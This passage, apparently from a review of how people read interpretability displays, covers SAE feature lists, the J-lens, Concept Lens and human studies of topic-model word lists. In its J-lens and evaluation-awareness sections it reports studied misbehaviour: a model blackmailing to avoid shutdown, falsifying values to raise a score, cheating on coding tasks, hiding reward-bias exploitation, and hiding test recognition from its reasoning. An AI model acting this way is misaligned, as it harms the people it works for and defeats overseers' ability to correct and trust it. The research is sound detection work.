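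Here k is a setting inside the SAE, not the length of a displayed list, but the same reasoning applies to any ranking with close scores. In the invented example, "lending" ranks third by excess, at 2.8, and "waiting" is just behind it at 2.5. A slight rewording could swap them, and "lending" would drop out of the top three even though hardly anything had changed. A longer list would include both, but it would have another close pair at its lower end. Some changes are legitimate, because a feature for a particular word should become inactive when a paraphrase removes that word.

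### Adding up the effects of single features

A reader who adds up the listed effects of individual features can badly misjudge what the features do together. Suppose a model's score for the answer "institution" is 2 if either or both of the features "lending" and "waiting" are active, and 0 if neither is. When both are active, switching off either one alone changes nothing, so each would have an effect of zero and neither would appear on the list. Switching off both would lower the score from 2 to 0.

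Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how common such interactions are. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features, removed random combinations of them and recorded how the model's behavior changed. They then fitted an additive model, in which each feature has a fixed effect:

$$g(S) \approx c + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

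Here $S$ is the set of features left in place, $g(S)$ is the measured behavior, $c$ is a constant and $\theta_i$ is the effect of feature $i$. The SAE Additivity Residual (SAR) is the share of the variance in $g$ that the best additive model can't explain. It is 0 if the effects add up.

For example, the four combinations of the invented pair give scores of 0, 2, 2 and 2, with a variance of 0.75. The best additive model has $c = 0.5$ and gives each feature an effect of 1, so it predicts 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Every prediction is off by 0.5, so the mean squared error is 0.25 and SAR is 0.25/0.75, or one third. An additive model can therefore recover part of the joint effect that measuring one feature at a time missed completely.

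Additive models did well for features already active on a prompt. The researchers tested six behaviors in three language models, including copying text and choosing between "is" and "are". The correlation between the predicted and actual ranking of new combinations averaged 0.978, and rose to 0.996 when the models allowed for interactions between pairs of features. SAE features were also more additive than random mixtures of the same 16 contributions, which is some evidence that they are good units for describing what the model does.

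Steering was much less predictable. The researchers combined 16 published steering directions in Llama 3.1 8B and measured the effect on 1,400 exam questions. The additive model left about 64% of the variance unexplained. Its ranking had a correlation of only 0.587 with the true one, and even with pairs of features the correlation reached only 0.779. Steering may be less additive partly because it pushes the model further from its normal state. In a separate test, halving the size of the removed contributions made effects more additive in eight of nine cases.

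These results probably overstate how well a reader can predict a combined effect by adding up single effects. Ma and colleagues fitted their additive models to measurements of combinations, while a display would usually show the effect of switching off one feature at a time. Those single-feature effects can be a worse guide to the combination, as in the invented pair. Adding them up is still a reasonable first guess for a list of naturally active features, but combined steering requires testing the combination itself.

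### Choosing features for the reader

The rules so far for choosing features have depended on the model. Another approach is to choose features that suit the reader, since people explaining things to each other never give every cause. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) draws on psychological research to argue for this. Dozens of events may lead to a fatal car accident, but an explanation would mention the unexpected lane change and not the ordinary speed of the traffic. People tend to select causes that are relevant, unusual, deliberate or open to change.

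Some selection rules already resemble these habits. Ranking features by how far they exceed their usual level favors unusual ones, and ranking them by effect favors those relevant to an outcome. By either standard, "past tense" is a bad entry in the list for the bank sentence.

Lai and colleagues focused on relevance to the reader's task. Participants judged whether movie reviews were positive or negative with help from a model, which highlighted the ten words most important to its prediction. The researchers trained a second, small model to predict which of these words people would consider relevant, and grayed out the others. The study provides evidence about readers, but they saw highlighted words from the reviews rather than concept labels.

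In a first study with 118 participants, people told the system which words they found relevant before judging 20 reviews, the same 20 for everyone. Compared with people who saw the ordinary highlights, they felt they understood the model better and found it more useful, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Many of the mistakes were on two of the reviews.

A second study, with 161 participants, used the judgments of earlier participants to decide which words to gray out. Some people saw the same 20 reviews, and again the selection made no significant difference to accuracy. Others saw randomly chosen reviews, and there accuracy rose from 74.6% to 81.8%. When the model was wrong, people followed it 31.5% of the time, down from 44.4%. On both sets of reviews, people reported a better understanding of the model.

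The gain in accuracy seems to come from removing bad evidence. When the model was wrong, the selection raised the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer from 35.9% to 43.5%. The grayed-out words included "this" and "movie", which people rightly saw as irrelevant to whether a review is positive. But the model relied on these words, so someone who wants to know how it works needs to see them. The study measured how well people felt they understood the model, not whether they actually did. Lai and colleagues grayed words out instead of removing them because they recognized the danger of hiding what the model relies on. For finding a model's errors, they suggest selecting what people would find surprising.

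In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) chose features partly for how easy they are to understand. The features were columns in tables of data, such as a customer's monthly charges or a patient's height. One dataset was about customers leaving a phone company and the other about whether patients smoke. People first rated how well they understood each feature, giving about 30 ratings per feature on average.

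The researchers then built two models for each dataset. One used the five most informative features. The other used the five that people had found easiest to understand from a slightly longer list, which had nine features for the phone company and eight for the patients. For the smoking data, this meant replacing a liver enzyme and a measure of kidney function with age and weight. The two models' accuracy differed by less than 0.2 percentage points after balancing for group size.

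A new group of 126 people evaluated explanations that named these features, and the analysis kept 119 of them. The two ways of asking gave different answers:

| | Phone company | Smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Rating on a scale from 10 to 50 (59 people): advantage of the understandable features | 1.03 points, not significant | 0.08 points, not significant |
| Choice between two explanations (60 people): estimated chance of preferring the understandable features | 64.5% | 71.5% |

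Rossberg and colleagues argue that a direct choice is more sensitive than a rating, and that their scale is unvalidated. They may be right, but the choices alone don't show how large the benefit is, because people who see only a tiny difference may still consistently choose the same option. The participants also only said which explanation they understood better, and nobody tested whether they could use it to predict what the model would do.

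More importantly, Rossberg and colleagues retrained the model on the easier features, so the explanation still described what the model used, whereas choosing easy labels for a list doesn't change the language model. If someone replaced "lending" with "seated posture" because sitting is easier to picture, the reader might like the list better, but "lending" would still have the largest effect on the answer. A short list helps because people can keep only a few concepts in mind at once, but that doesn't justify presenting the easiest labels as if they were the most important.

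### How hard cherry-picking is to detect

Someone who is free to choose which features to show the reader can choose them to serve their own interests. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) examines how well an outsider could detect this in counterfactual explanations, which state how an input would have to change for the model to give a different answer. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that she would have received the loan with a higher income, without mentioning that the model would also have accepted her if she had been a man.

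Under one definition, an explanation is cherry-picked if it is not the best available by the criterion the provider was supposed to use. This is hard to check because the provider can look at all the explanations, choose one, and then announce a reasonable criterion that ranks it first.

In one test on census data, a fictional provider claimed only to prefer explanations that changed as few facts as possible, but it also avoided those that mentioned sex, marital status or family relationship. An auditor who had the full stated procedure compared its results with the provider's explanations. The auditor found nothing wrong for the first ten people in the data, but among the first 100, eight explanations were worse than those the stated procedure would have given.

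Detection became harder when the auditor didn't know the random seeds, the numbers that determine the procedure's random steps. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the version that avoided the sensitive facts scored better than the honest one. Rerunning the provider's code would not solve the problem, because it shows that the explanation could have come from the stated procedure, but not how many other explanations the provider threw away.

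Lists of features are easier to check in one respect. Once the model, SAE, text and rule are fixed, the ranking normally involves no chance, so another person can reproduce it exactly. But the researcher still chooses the SAE, layer, token, rule and k. In the bank example, a researcher who wanted "riverside" at the top could define "above its usual level" as a ratio, and the definition would look reasonable. A researcher who tried many layers before finding a striking list would be just as hard to catch. The study by Hinns and colleagues doesn't measure how often this happens, and researchers may do it without intending to mislead.

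### Showcase features and random samples

Papers often introduce features through their best examples, such as Anthropic's "transit infrastructure" feature, which made Claude mention a bridge. Such examples can prove that a kind of feature exists, but they can't show how common it is. Even if only 1% of the features in a dictionary of 16,384 had accurate labels, that would be about 164 features, more than enough to fill a paper with convincing examples.

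A random sample would quickly expose the problem, because 20 random features from this dictionary would have only about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of including even one accurate label. But even if all 20 labels in a random sample were accurate, the true share of inaccurate labels could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

The sample also has to match the question. Korznikov and colleagues labeled 200 random features from each SAE, which is a good way to compare dictionaries. But this gives every feature equal weight, while a reader of lists sees frequently active features far more often than rare ones. To find out how well the lists work, researchers should choose random texts and evaluate the features the rule selects for them.

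The inputs need to be chosen as carefully as the features. Lai and colleagues reached different conclusions about accuracy when they used 20 fixed reviews than when they drew a new random sample for each participant, even though they had not picked the fixed reviews to make a point. Grindrod chose his word from *Moby-Dick* because so few features were active on it, so it is a poor guide to a typical list.

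### What a display should disclose

Hinns and colleagues recommend that providers publish their whole procedure and fix open choices in advance, and that each field agree on common standards. For a list of labels, the most useful information would be:

- the model, layer and SAE, and the token or stretch of text that the list describes
- the exact rule, including the texts that define a feature's usual level or the output that defines its effect
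- each feature's number and score, with a plus or minus sign for effects
- how many features were active, how many the list shows, and the score of the first one left out
- any features that someone added, removed or moved by hand, and any that the display skipped because they had no label
- whether the text is a random example or a chosen one, and which other rules, layers or texts the researchers tried

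Most of this would fit in a caption. For the bank sentence, the caption could read: "Top 3 of 6 active features at the final token, by activation minus average activation on web text: seated posture 4.5, female pronoun 4, lending 2.8. Next: waiting 2.5." Readers would then know that half of the active features were left out, that "waiting" only just missed the list, and that a feature with a high average activation could be absent even if it was the most active. To show that "riverside" was pushing the answer in the opposite direction, the display would need a second list, ranked by effect.

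## Word lists read directly from an activation

Some displays show the reader words from the model's own vocabulary instead of written labels. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, scores every token in that vocabulary for a given activation vector and shows the reader the highest-scoring tokens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because nobody writes the labels, nobody can misdescribe a feature or give a hundred features the same label. But the reader still has to know what a word's rank means. Gurnee's team tested how the words relate to the model's behavior but did not test what people conclude from reading them.

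### From an activation to a ranking

Researchers first work out how a slight change in an activation changes the model's later outputs. They do this once for each layer $\ell$ and can then apply the result to any text.

1. Run the model on a prompt and take the activation vector $h_{\ell,t}$ at token $t$. Calculate how a tiny change in each of its numbers would change each number in the final-layer vectors, both at the same token and at every later token $t'$. These rates of change form a matrix, the Jacobian.
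2. Average the Jacobians over all starting tokens, all later tokens and a thousand prompts that resemble ordinary training text. This gives a single matrix $J_\ell$.
3. To read a new activation, multiply it by $J_\ell$. The result estimates what the activation contributes to the final layer.
4. Rescale the result and multiply it by $W_U$, the matrix that the model itself uses to turn final vectors into scores for tokens.
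5. Sort the tokens by score.

In symbols,

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\;t,\;t'\ge t}{\text{average}}\;\frac{\partial z_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

$$s = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $z_{t'}$ is the final-layer vector at token $t'$, and $s$ holds one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, without changing their order.

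Suppose that activation vectors had only two numbers, and that $W_U$ took the first as the score for "ant" and the second as the score for "spider". An activation of (2, 1) would then seem to favor "ant". This is how the older logit lens would read it, because it applies $W_U$ directly to the activation. But if later layers on average halve the first number and also add its original value to the second, then

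$$J_\ell h_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the J-lens puts "spider" first. In real models the two lenses agree closely in the last several layers and differ in earlier ones, where more processing remains.

### What a high rank means

A word ranks high on the list if, averaged over many contexts, an activation like this one would make the model more likely to produce it, now or later. The model may never produce the word in the text at hand. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, and added the direction for "lightning" to its activations while it processed this message. The model produced "lightning" when it had to name the thought, but not earlier in its answer.

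It is not obvious why an average of Jacobians should work at all. A Jacobian describes tiny changes, and a real activation is not a tiny change. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offer a mathematical explanation. Let $f(h)$ be the average of the final-layer vectors that follow an activation $h$. Integration by parts shows that the average Jacobian of $f$ depends only on the values of $f$ and on the probability density $p$ of the activations:

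$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(h)\,\nabla \log p(h)^{\top}\big]$$

If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then $\nabla \log p(h) = -\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$, and the formula becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\Sigma^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear prediction of $f(h)$ from $h$. Under this assumption, the J-lens gives the best linear estimate of how an activation shifts the model's expected future outputs.

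Real activations are not exactly Gaussian, and the rest of the model is not linear. In the small model Qwen3 8B, Yan and colleagues found that both errors grow with distance from the final layer, which would explain why lists from early layers make little sense. But the equality is probably only part of the explanation. Gurnee and colleagues also tried the tuned lens, which trains a linear map to predict the model's output, and found that it tends to skip the intermediate steps and show the answer. The comparison is inexact because the tuned lens has a different target, but it suggests that readers need more than a good linear prediction of the output.

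Yan and colleagues also asked how much of a word's rank comes from "now" and how much from "later". They built several versions of the lens from different pairs of tokens, and counted the combinations of layer and position at which the top ten words included a known intermediate concept:

| Pairs of tokens used to build the lens | Average count over six tasks |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 18.7 |
| The 20% with the strongest effects | 22.1 |
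| The 1% with the strongest effects | 16.5 |
| Only effects on the same position | 17.1 |
| Only effects on later positions | 15.0 |

A lens that uses no later positions still recovers most of the concepts, and so does one that uses only later positions. A reader therefore can't sort the list into words for the current position and words for later ones. These are early results from one model, and the researchers describe their work as unfinished.

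### "Count to five and introspect deeply"

Gurnee and colleagues illustrate their display with a prompt to which Sonnet 4.5 responds only by counting to five. As it counts, "halfway" and "done" appear in the word lists. The words "thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness" also rank near the top until the last few layers, where the next output token replaces them.

Neither "halfway" nor "done" occurs in the prompt or the output, so they can't simply be copied from the text. A reader who knows the task can reasonably infer that the model's state includes something about progress through the count. This doesn't show that the model needs that information to count, because nobody removed "halfway" to see whether the counting failed. "Done" also doesn't mean that the model is about to write "done", since it never does.

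"Consciousness" supports a weaker conclusion. The prompt asks the model to introspect, and people associate consciousness with introspection. In a separate experiment, Gurnee and colleagues found that mentioning a concept could bring it into the list almost as strongly as telling the model to concentrate on it. The word therefore shows that the request activated related vocabulary, but not that the model is conscious, believes it is, or is examining its own state. The word is equally consistent with "I am conscious" and "I have no consciousness".

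All of this relies on knowing the prompt. Someone who saw only "halfway", "done" and "consciousness" might picture a patient waking from an anesthetic.

### Swapping and removing words

Each word has its own direction at each layer, so researchers can edit an activation and see whether the model's answer changes accordingly. To swap two words with directions $v_s$ and $v_t$, Gurnee and colleagues calculate how much of each direction the activation contains and exchange the two amounts:

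$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad V = [\,v_s\;\; v_t\,], \qquad c = V^{\dagger}h$$

Here $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, $c$ holds the two amounts, and $\sigma$ exchanges them. If an activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", after the swap it contains 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and the rest is unchanged.

When the prompt asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appears in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains it. Swapping it for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, such swaps put the expected new answer first 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

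The researchers also swapped the answers themselves at different layers, to check whether the "spider" swap changes the answer directly because the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8". Swapping the intermediate word took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has worked out "8".

They also asked whether the word directions matter more than the rest of the activation. They found a vector for each concept without using the lens, and split each vector into a part that a few word directions can express and a remainder. The remainder accounted for about 93% of the variance in the first test below and 85–90% in the second.

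| Test | Swapping the word directions | Swapping the part they express | Swapping the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item it has silently chosen: new item reaches the top five answers | 88% | 59% | 5% |
| Two-step questions: new answer comes first | 60% | 61% | 28% |

Even the remainder's small effect seems to depend on the word directions. When the researchers held the relevant directions at their original values, the effect fell to zero in the first test and 6% in the second. This is much better evidence than most SAE labels have, because it links the listed words to the model's answers and not just to the texts that activate a feature.

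The swaps still fail often. In another test, one edit had to work for several questions, such as those about a country's capital, language and continent. The edit put the expected answer first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Most failures involved words that were only weakly present before the swap. Country names worked best and number words worked badly, perhaps because the model handles small numbers elsewhere, or because its representation of them doesn't match the directions for their names.

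Removing words from an activation can also affect behavior. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lists early on. When the researchers removed the directions for 28 such tokens, the model called the scenario a test in its written reasoning in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The words therefore seem to have helped prevent blackmail, though the model still declined in 93% of runs. The comparison was with an unedited model, without the random-direction control used in the steering experiments on Qwen and Gemma.

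### Listed but unused, used but unlisted

A word that affects some of the model's answers may play no part in its current task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages and swapped the language's name in its internal state, for example replacing "Spanish" with "French". When asked what language the Spanish passage was in, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when it only had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lists about equally often in all these tasks. A reader who saw it during the continuation could correctly infer that the model's state included the language's name, but would be wrong to conclude that the name was keeping the text in Spanish.

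A word can also be missing from the lists when the model knows and uses the information, so readers can infer little from its absence. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke them at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet numbers appeared in the lists only when the researchers asked for the length or for the first letter of that number. Likewise, "past" was missing while the model correctly continued a story in the past tense, but appeared when the researchers asked when the story took place.

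Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a listed word as being on the model's mind. This helps correct the mistake of reading the list as a prediction of the next words. But it could also suggest that the model is processing nothing else, although the word directions account for less than 10% of the variance in the activations.

### Related words, fragments and missing grammar

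A listed word may stand for something broader than itself, so the words are a better guide as a group than individually. When the model had read only "shark" at the start of a list of animals, the lens showed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". A reader might conclude that the text was about whales or submarines, though it had mentioned neither. As the list went on, animal words filled the ranking whether or not the model had read them yet.

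Gurnee and colleagues estimated that about 25 word directions are active at once in the middle layers. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the study, object that many of the 25 may be redundant, because several words can describe one object or scene (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Gurnee's team responded with further analyses using lists of unrelated words. Only about six of the words the model had read so far were present at a time across all the middle layers, and only one or two in any single layer. A list of 25 words may therefore represent just one or two ideas.

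The lens also gives the words without grammar. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might mean that a spider has eight legs, or that someone is asking whether it does. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model edited a file to improve a performance score, and "manipulation" appeared in the lens output as it wrote the false values. Anthropic's summary describes this as revealing the model's intentions. That is plausible given what the model did, but the word alone could also refer to ordinary data manipulation, or express a judgment about the edit rather than a reason for it.

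Words for emotions need similarly careful interpretation. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about a concept while copying a sentence, the concept usually appeared in the word lists anyway. "Damn" also appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the same model before it was trained as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as a sign that the model registered its failure, but say the instruction itself might have produced the word. In the external commentary, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long point out that thinking that something is bad does not itself feel bad. On that view, "damn" could show that the model represents a failure without showing that it feels frustration.

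### Layers, positions and pinned words

The same token can yield different lists at different layers. In one test, the model had to compute 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. At a token in the middle of "crookedly", the lists contained "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and finally "edly", the rest of the word it was copying. Someone who saw only the last list would think the model was only copying, and someone who saw only the "nine" list might report the wrong answer.

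Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100 and find that the lists are most informative from about 38 to 92. Earlier lists are mostly noise, and later ones mostly show the next token. But a ranking always has a top ten, so a list from layer 20 looks as complete as one from layer 60. Even in the middle layers, the researchers can't make sense of some lists, and they don't know whether these are noise or show something they fail to recognize.

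The word list also depends on which token it is read from. The researchers gave ordinary coding requests to a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" were most common when the researchers made the answer begin with "I" and read the lens at that token. These words were less common on average over the first 20 tokens of the model's own answers. A display that showed only the "I" would suggest a more constant signal than there is.

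The interactive display also lets users pin words to track their rank across every layer and position. Pinning is useful for testing an idea about the model, but it summarizes the model's state poorly because the chart omits whatever else ranked highly. It also makes coincidences easy to find. Reading a 40-token prompt at 25 layers gives 1,000 lists of ten tokens each. If these lists were drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token would appear in 0.1 of them on average, and a group of 28 related tokens would appear 2.8 times in all. Real lists are far from random, but a single striking word is weak evidence until the user has compared it with results from other prompts.

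Comparisons of this kind make the best examples convincing. One model had learned to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 words even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", but never appeared for a version of the model without the hidden aim. However, the researchers knew which two words to look for because they already knew the aim. Someone who didn't know it might have overlooked them among words like "chat", "assistant" and "prompt".

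### Concepts that take more than one token

The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to realize they belong together. Sometimes only half of the name appears. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, asked a small Llama model for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", the model should first identify a black hole, but the J-lens listed "black" in eighth place, which a reader would probably take to mean the color.

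Their method, Concept Lens, completes such fragments in two stages. First, it gives the model the original text and a highly ranked token, and prompts it to complete the token into possible concepts, such as "black hole". Second, it tests each candidate against the activation. It prompts the model to remember the candidate while reading an unrelated sentence about Paris, then subtracts the activations typical of that sentence. The remainder should represent the candidate. The method ranks candidates by how closely the remainder's direction matches that of the original activation, after adjusting for the difference in layers.

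In tests of five models on 2,400 questions with a known intermediate concept, the full concept reached the top ten in 36.6% of cases. The rate was 54.5% with the R-lens, another method for ranking single tokens, and 21.7% with Template Lens, which compares the activation with a list of concepts fixed in advance. The scoring was lenient, since a concept counted if it reached the top ten at any layer in the middle range.

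Most failures occurred in the first stage. When Gong and colleagues added the correct concept to the candidates, it reached the top ten in 80–99% of cases. The candidates come partly from the text. Given the text and the correct first token, but not the activation, the models completed the concept correctly 89.9% of the time. The second stage gives some protection against guesses, because a candidate's score doesn't depend on how likely the model was to suggest it. But a concept that has little to do with the text, which is the kind a reader would most want to discover, may never become a candidate.

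### Whether word groups can detect evaluation awareness

The blackmail experiment suggests that when "fake" and "fictional" rank highly in these lists, the model may have recognized a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tested whether groups of words could predict this recognition on individual prompts. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer when it recognized an evaluation, and to stop mentioning evaluations in its reasoning. They then used the sign to check the predictions.

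The researchers built the lens on the original model, which had not learned what the sign meant, and applied it to the trained one. They tested 22 ways of scoring a prompt, all of which added up the probabilities that the lens gave to words about evaluation. Some also subtracted the total for words about real use or for unrelated words. The researchers measured each method by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen prompt with the sign scores higher than one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

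| Set of prompts | Anthropic's word list | Best of the 22 methods |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

The best method did slightly better than the best alternatives Donnelly and colleagues tried, but they conclude that none is reliable. Its score of 0.717 is probably too high, because they picked the method with the highest result on these same prompts. The score also combines results that range from fairly good on WildChat to no better than guessing on Triggers.

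Anthropic's list may have done poorly partly because of what the § sign measures. The trained model used § mainly on prompts that look like exam questions. It appeared in 99.7% of answers on one multiple-choice test when the instructions identified the model as one that uses the sign. The figure was 0.2% on a set of agentic misalignment scenarios, the type of test that includes the blackmail story. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" fit a staged story better than an exam, so they could be useful evidence of suspicion in the blackmail scenario and still fail to predict § on a set of reasoning problems. Before using a group of words as an alarm, researchers would need to test it on the kind of evaluation they care about, and on prompts that played no part in choosing the words.

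## What people inferred in experiments

A reader can draw the wrong conclusion from a list of accurate labels. Researchers have to test people to find out how often this happens, and have mostly done so in four ways. Suppose someone sees four tokens that a feature promotes: "her", "she", "herself" and "hers".

| Test | Example question | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | How clear is this list? | The reader feels that they understand it |
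| Naming the theme | What do these words have in common? | The reader can put a pattern into words |
| Spotting an intruder | Which word did we add: her, she, river, herself, hers? | The other words look as if they belong together |
| Forward prediction | What will the model write next? | The reader can use the list to anticipate the model |

Only forward prediction compares the reader's conclusion with what the model does. Most people would rate this list as clear, label it "female pronouns" and spot "river" as the word that doesn't belong. But they may not predict that the model's next word will be "she" if they think the words describe the text it has already processed.

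Ratings are the weakest of these tests because no rating can be marked wrong. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that Bricken's team gave people labeling features the instruction "On a scale of 0-3, rate your confidence in this interpretation". Someone who had seen only the Quora questions for BERT's neuron 221 could have given the label "meanings of songs" a 3. Similarly, in the first experiment by Lai and colleagues, people felt that they understood the model better but did not judge the reviews significantly more accurately.

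### Lists of words from topic models

People were reading lists of top words from topic models long before sparse autoencoders existed. A topic model is a statistical method that treats each document in a collection as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a set of probabilities for words. The topics have no names, so researchers display the most probable words of each one. A topic from *New York Times* articles might appear as "play, film, movie, theater, production, star, director, stage", and a reader would probably call it "film and theater".

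For years, researchers assumed that such lists made sense to people. Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested this assumption in large user studies. They called their first test word intrusion:

1. Choose a topic at random and take its five most probable words.
2. Add an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another one. This prevents people from spotting the intruder just because it is rare.
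3. Shuffle the six words and ask people which one doesn't belong.

When people are asked which word doesn't belong in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most choose "apple". With "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", they can only guess. A topic's score is the share of people who pick the word that doesn't belong, called the intruder. Random guessing would score about 17%.

Chang and colleagues tested three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 or 150 topics, on articles from the *New York Times* and Wikipedia. Eight workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk completed each item. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the best-known kind of topic model, did best in most cases. The correlated topic model was usually the best at predicting the words of new documents, but people did worst with its topics. So a model can become better at predicting words while its word lists become harder for people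 to understand.

One of the LDA topics contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put it in the topic. Their choice was sensible, since the other four words suggest politics. But the model had grouped the words by how they occur in the newspaper, where local politicians may have often argued about taxis. A reader who dismissed "taxis" as noise would have misunderstood the topic.

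Topics were also somewhat harder when their words had more dictionary meanings (a correlation of −0.24), which is a reason to be careful with one-word labels such as "bank". We can learn little from these results about labels for names or grammar. The researchers removed proper nouns because early versions of the test required too much general knowledge. They also told people to go by meaning, not by grammar or spelling, so "plural nouns" would have made no sense as a theme.

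### Matching lists to a document

In their second test, topic intrusion, Chang and colleagues showed people a document's title and opening sentences along with four topics, each represented by its eight most probable words. Three were the topics to which the model gave the largest shares of the document, and the fourth was a random topic with a low share. People had to find the one that didn't belong.

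The score takes account of how bad a mistake is. If $\theta_{\text{true}}$ is the share of the document that the model assigns to the real intruder, and $\theta_{\text{chosen}}$ is the share of the topic that the person picked, then

$$\text{topic log odds} = \text{average over people of } \big(\log \theta_{\text{true}} - \log \theta_{\text{chosen}}\big)$$

A correct choice scores 0. If the intruder has a share of 0.1% and someone picks a topic with a share of 10%, they score log(0.001/0.1), about −4.6.

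People agreed with the model on texts about specific subjects, such as the Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, but disagreed on the article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce. A short list of features is probably also hardest to interpret for wide-ranging texts like this.

Reading a list of feature labels is more like topic intrusion than word intrusion. The labels describe several components that are active in one text, as the three real topics do, while word intrusion tests the words for a single component. But people in the topic test could see the document and only had to decide which list of words didn't fit. Someone who has only the labels must infer what the text is about, and Chang and colleagues did not test that.

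### When automatic scores replaced readers

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so later researchers scored topics automatically by how often their words occur together. The usual measure for two words $a$ and $b$ is normalized pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{NPMI}(a,b) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}}{-\log P(a,b)}$$

Here $P(a)$ is the share of short stretches of text that contain $a$, and $P(a,b)$ is the share that contain both words. If each word occurs in 1% of the stretches and they occur together in 0.5%, their NPMI is log 50 / log 200, or 0.74. Words that always occur together would score 1, and unrelated words would score 0. A topic's score combines the scores of all the pairs among its top words.

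The measure had agreed reasonably well with human judgments of older topic models, and researchers kept using it for newer models built with neural networks. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) reviewed forty papers on neural topic models that claimed more coherent topics, and found that none had tested that claim systematically with people. They then ran both rating and word intrusion tasks on LDA and two neural models, with at least fifteen people per topic.

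One of the neural models, D-VAE, scored clearly best on NPMI, an automatic measure. When people judged the topics, D-VAE did better than LDA in word intrusion, but LDA got better ratings. Even the best automatic measures showed a significant difference between two sets of topics about a fifth of the time when people saw no meaningful difference.

For some topics, the tests give very different results. Ratings run from 1 to 3, and random guessing would again find the intruder 17% of the time.

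| Some of the topic's words | NPMI | Average rating | Found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year, market | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| condolences, mourns, mourn, board_of_directors, heartfelt | 0.38 | 2.60 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured, patients | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |

In the first row, most people found the intruder but did not think the words were closely related. An ordinary word probably stands out among financial abbreviations even to someone who can't read them. In the third row, people gave the words a high rating, but few found the intruder. Success on one test is therefore weak evidence of success on the other, and neither shows that the reader knows what the topic is for.

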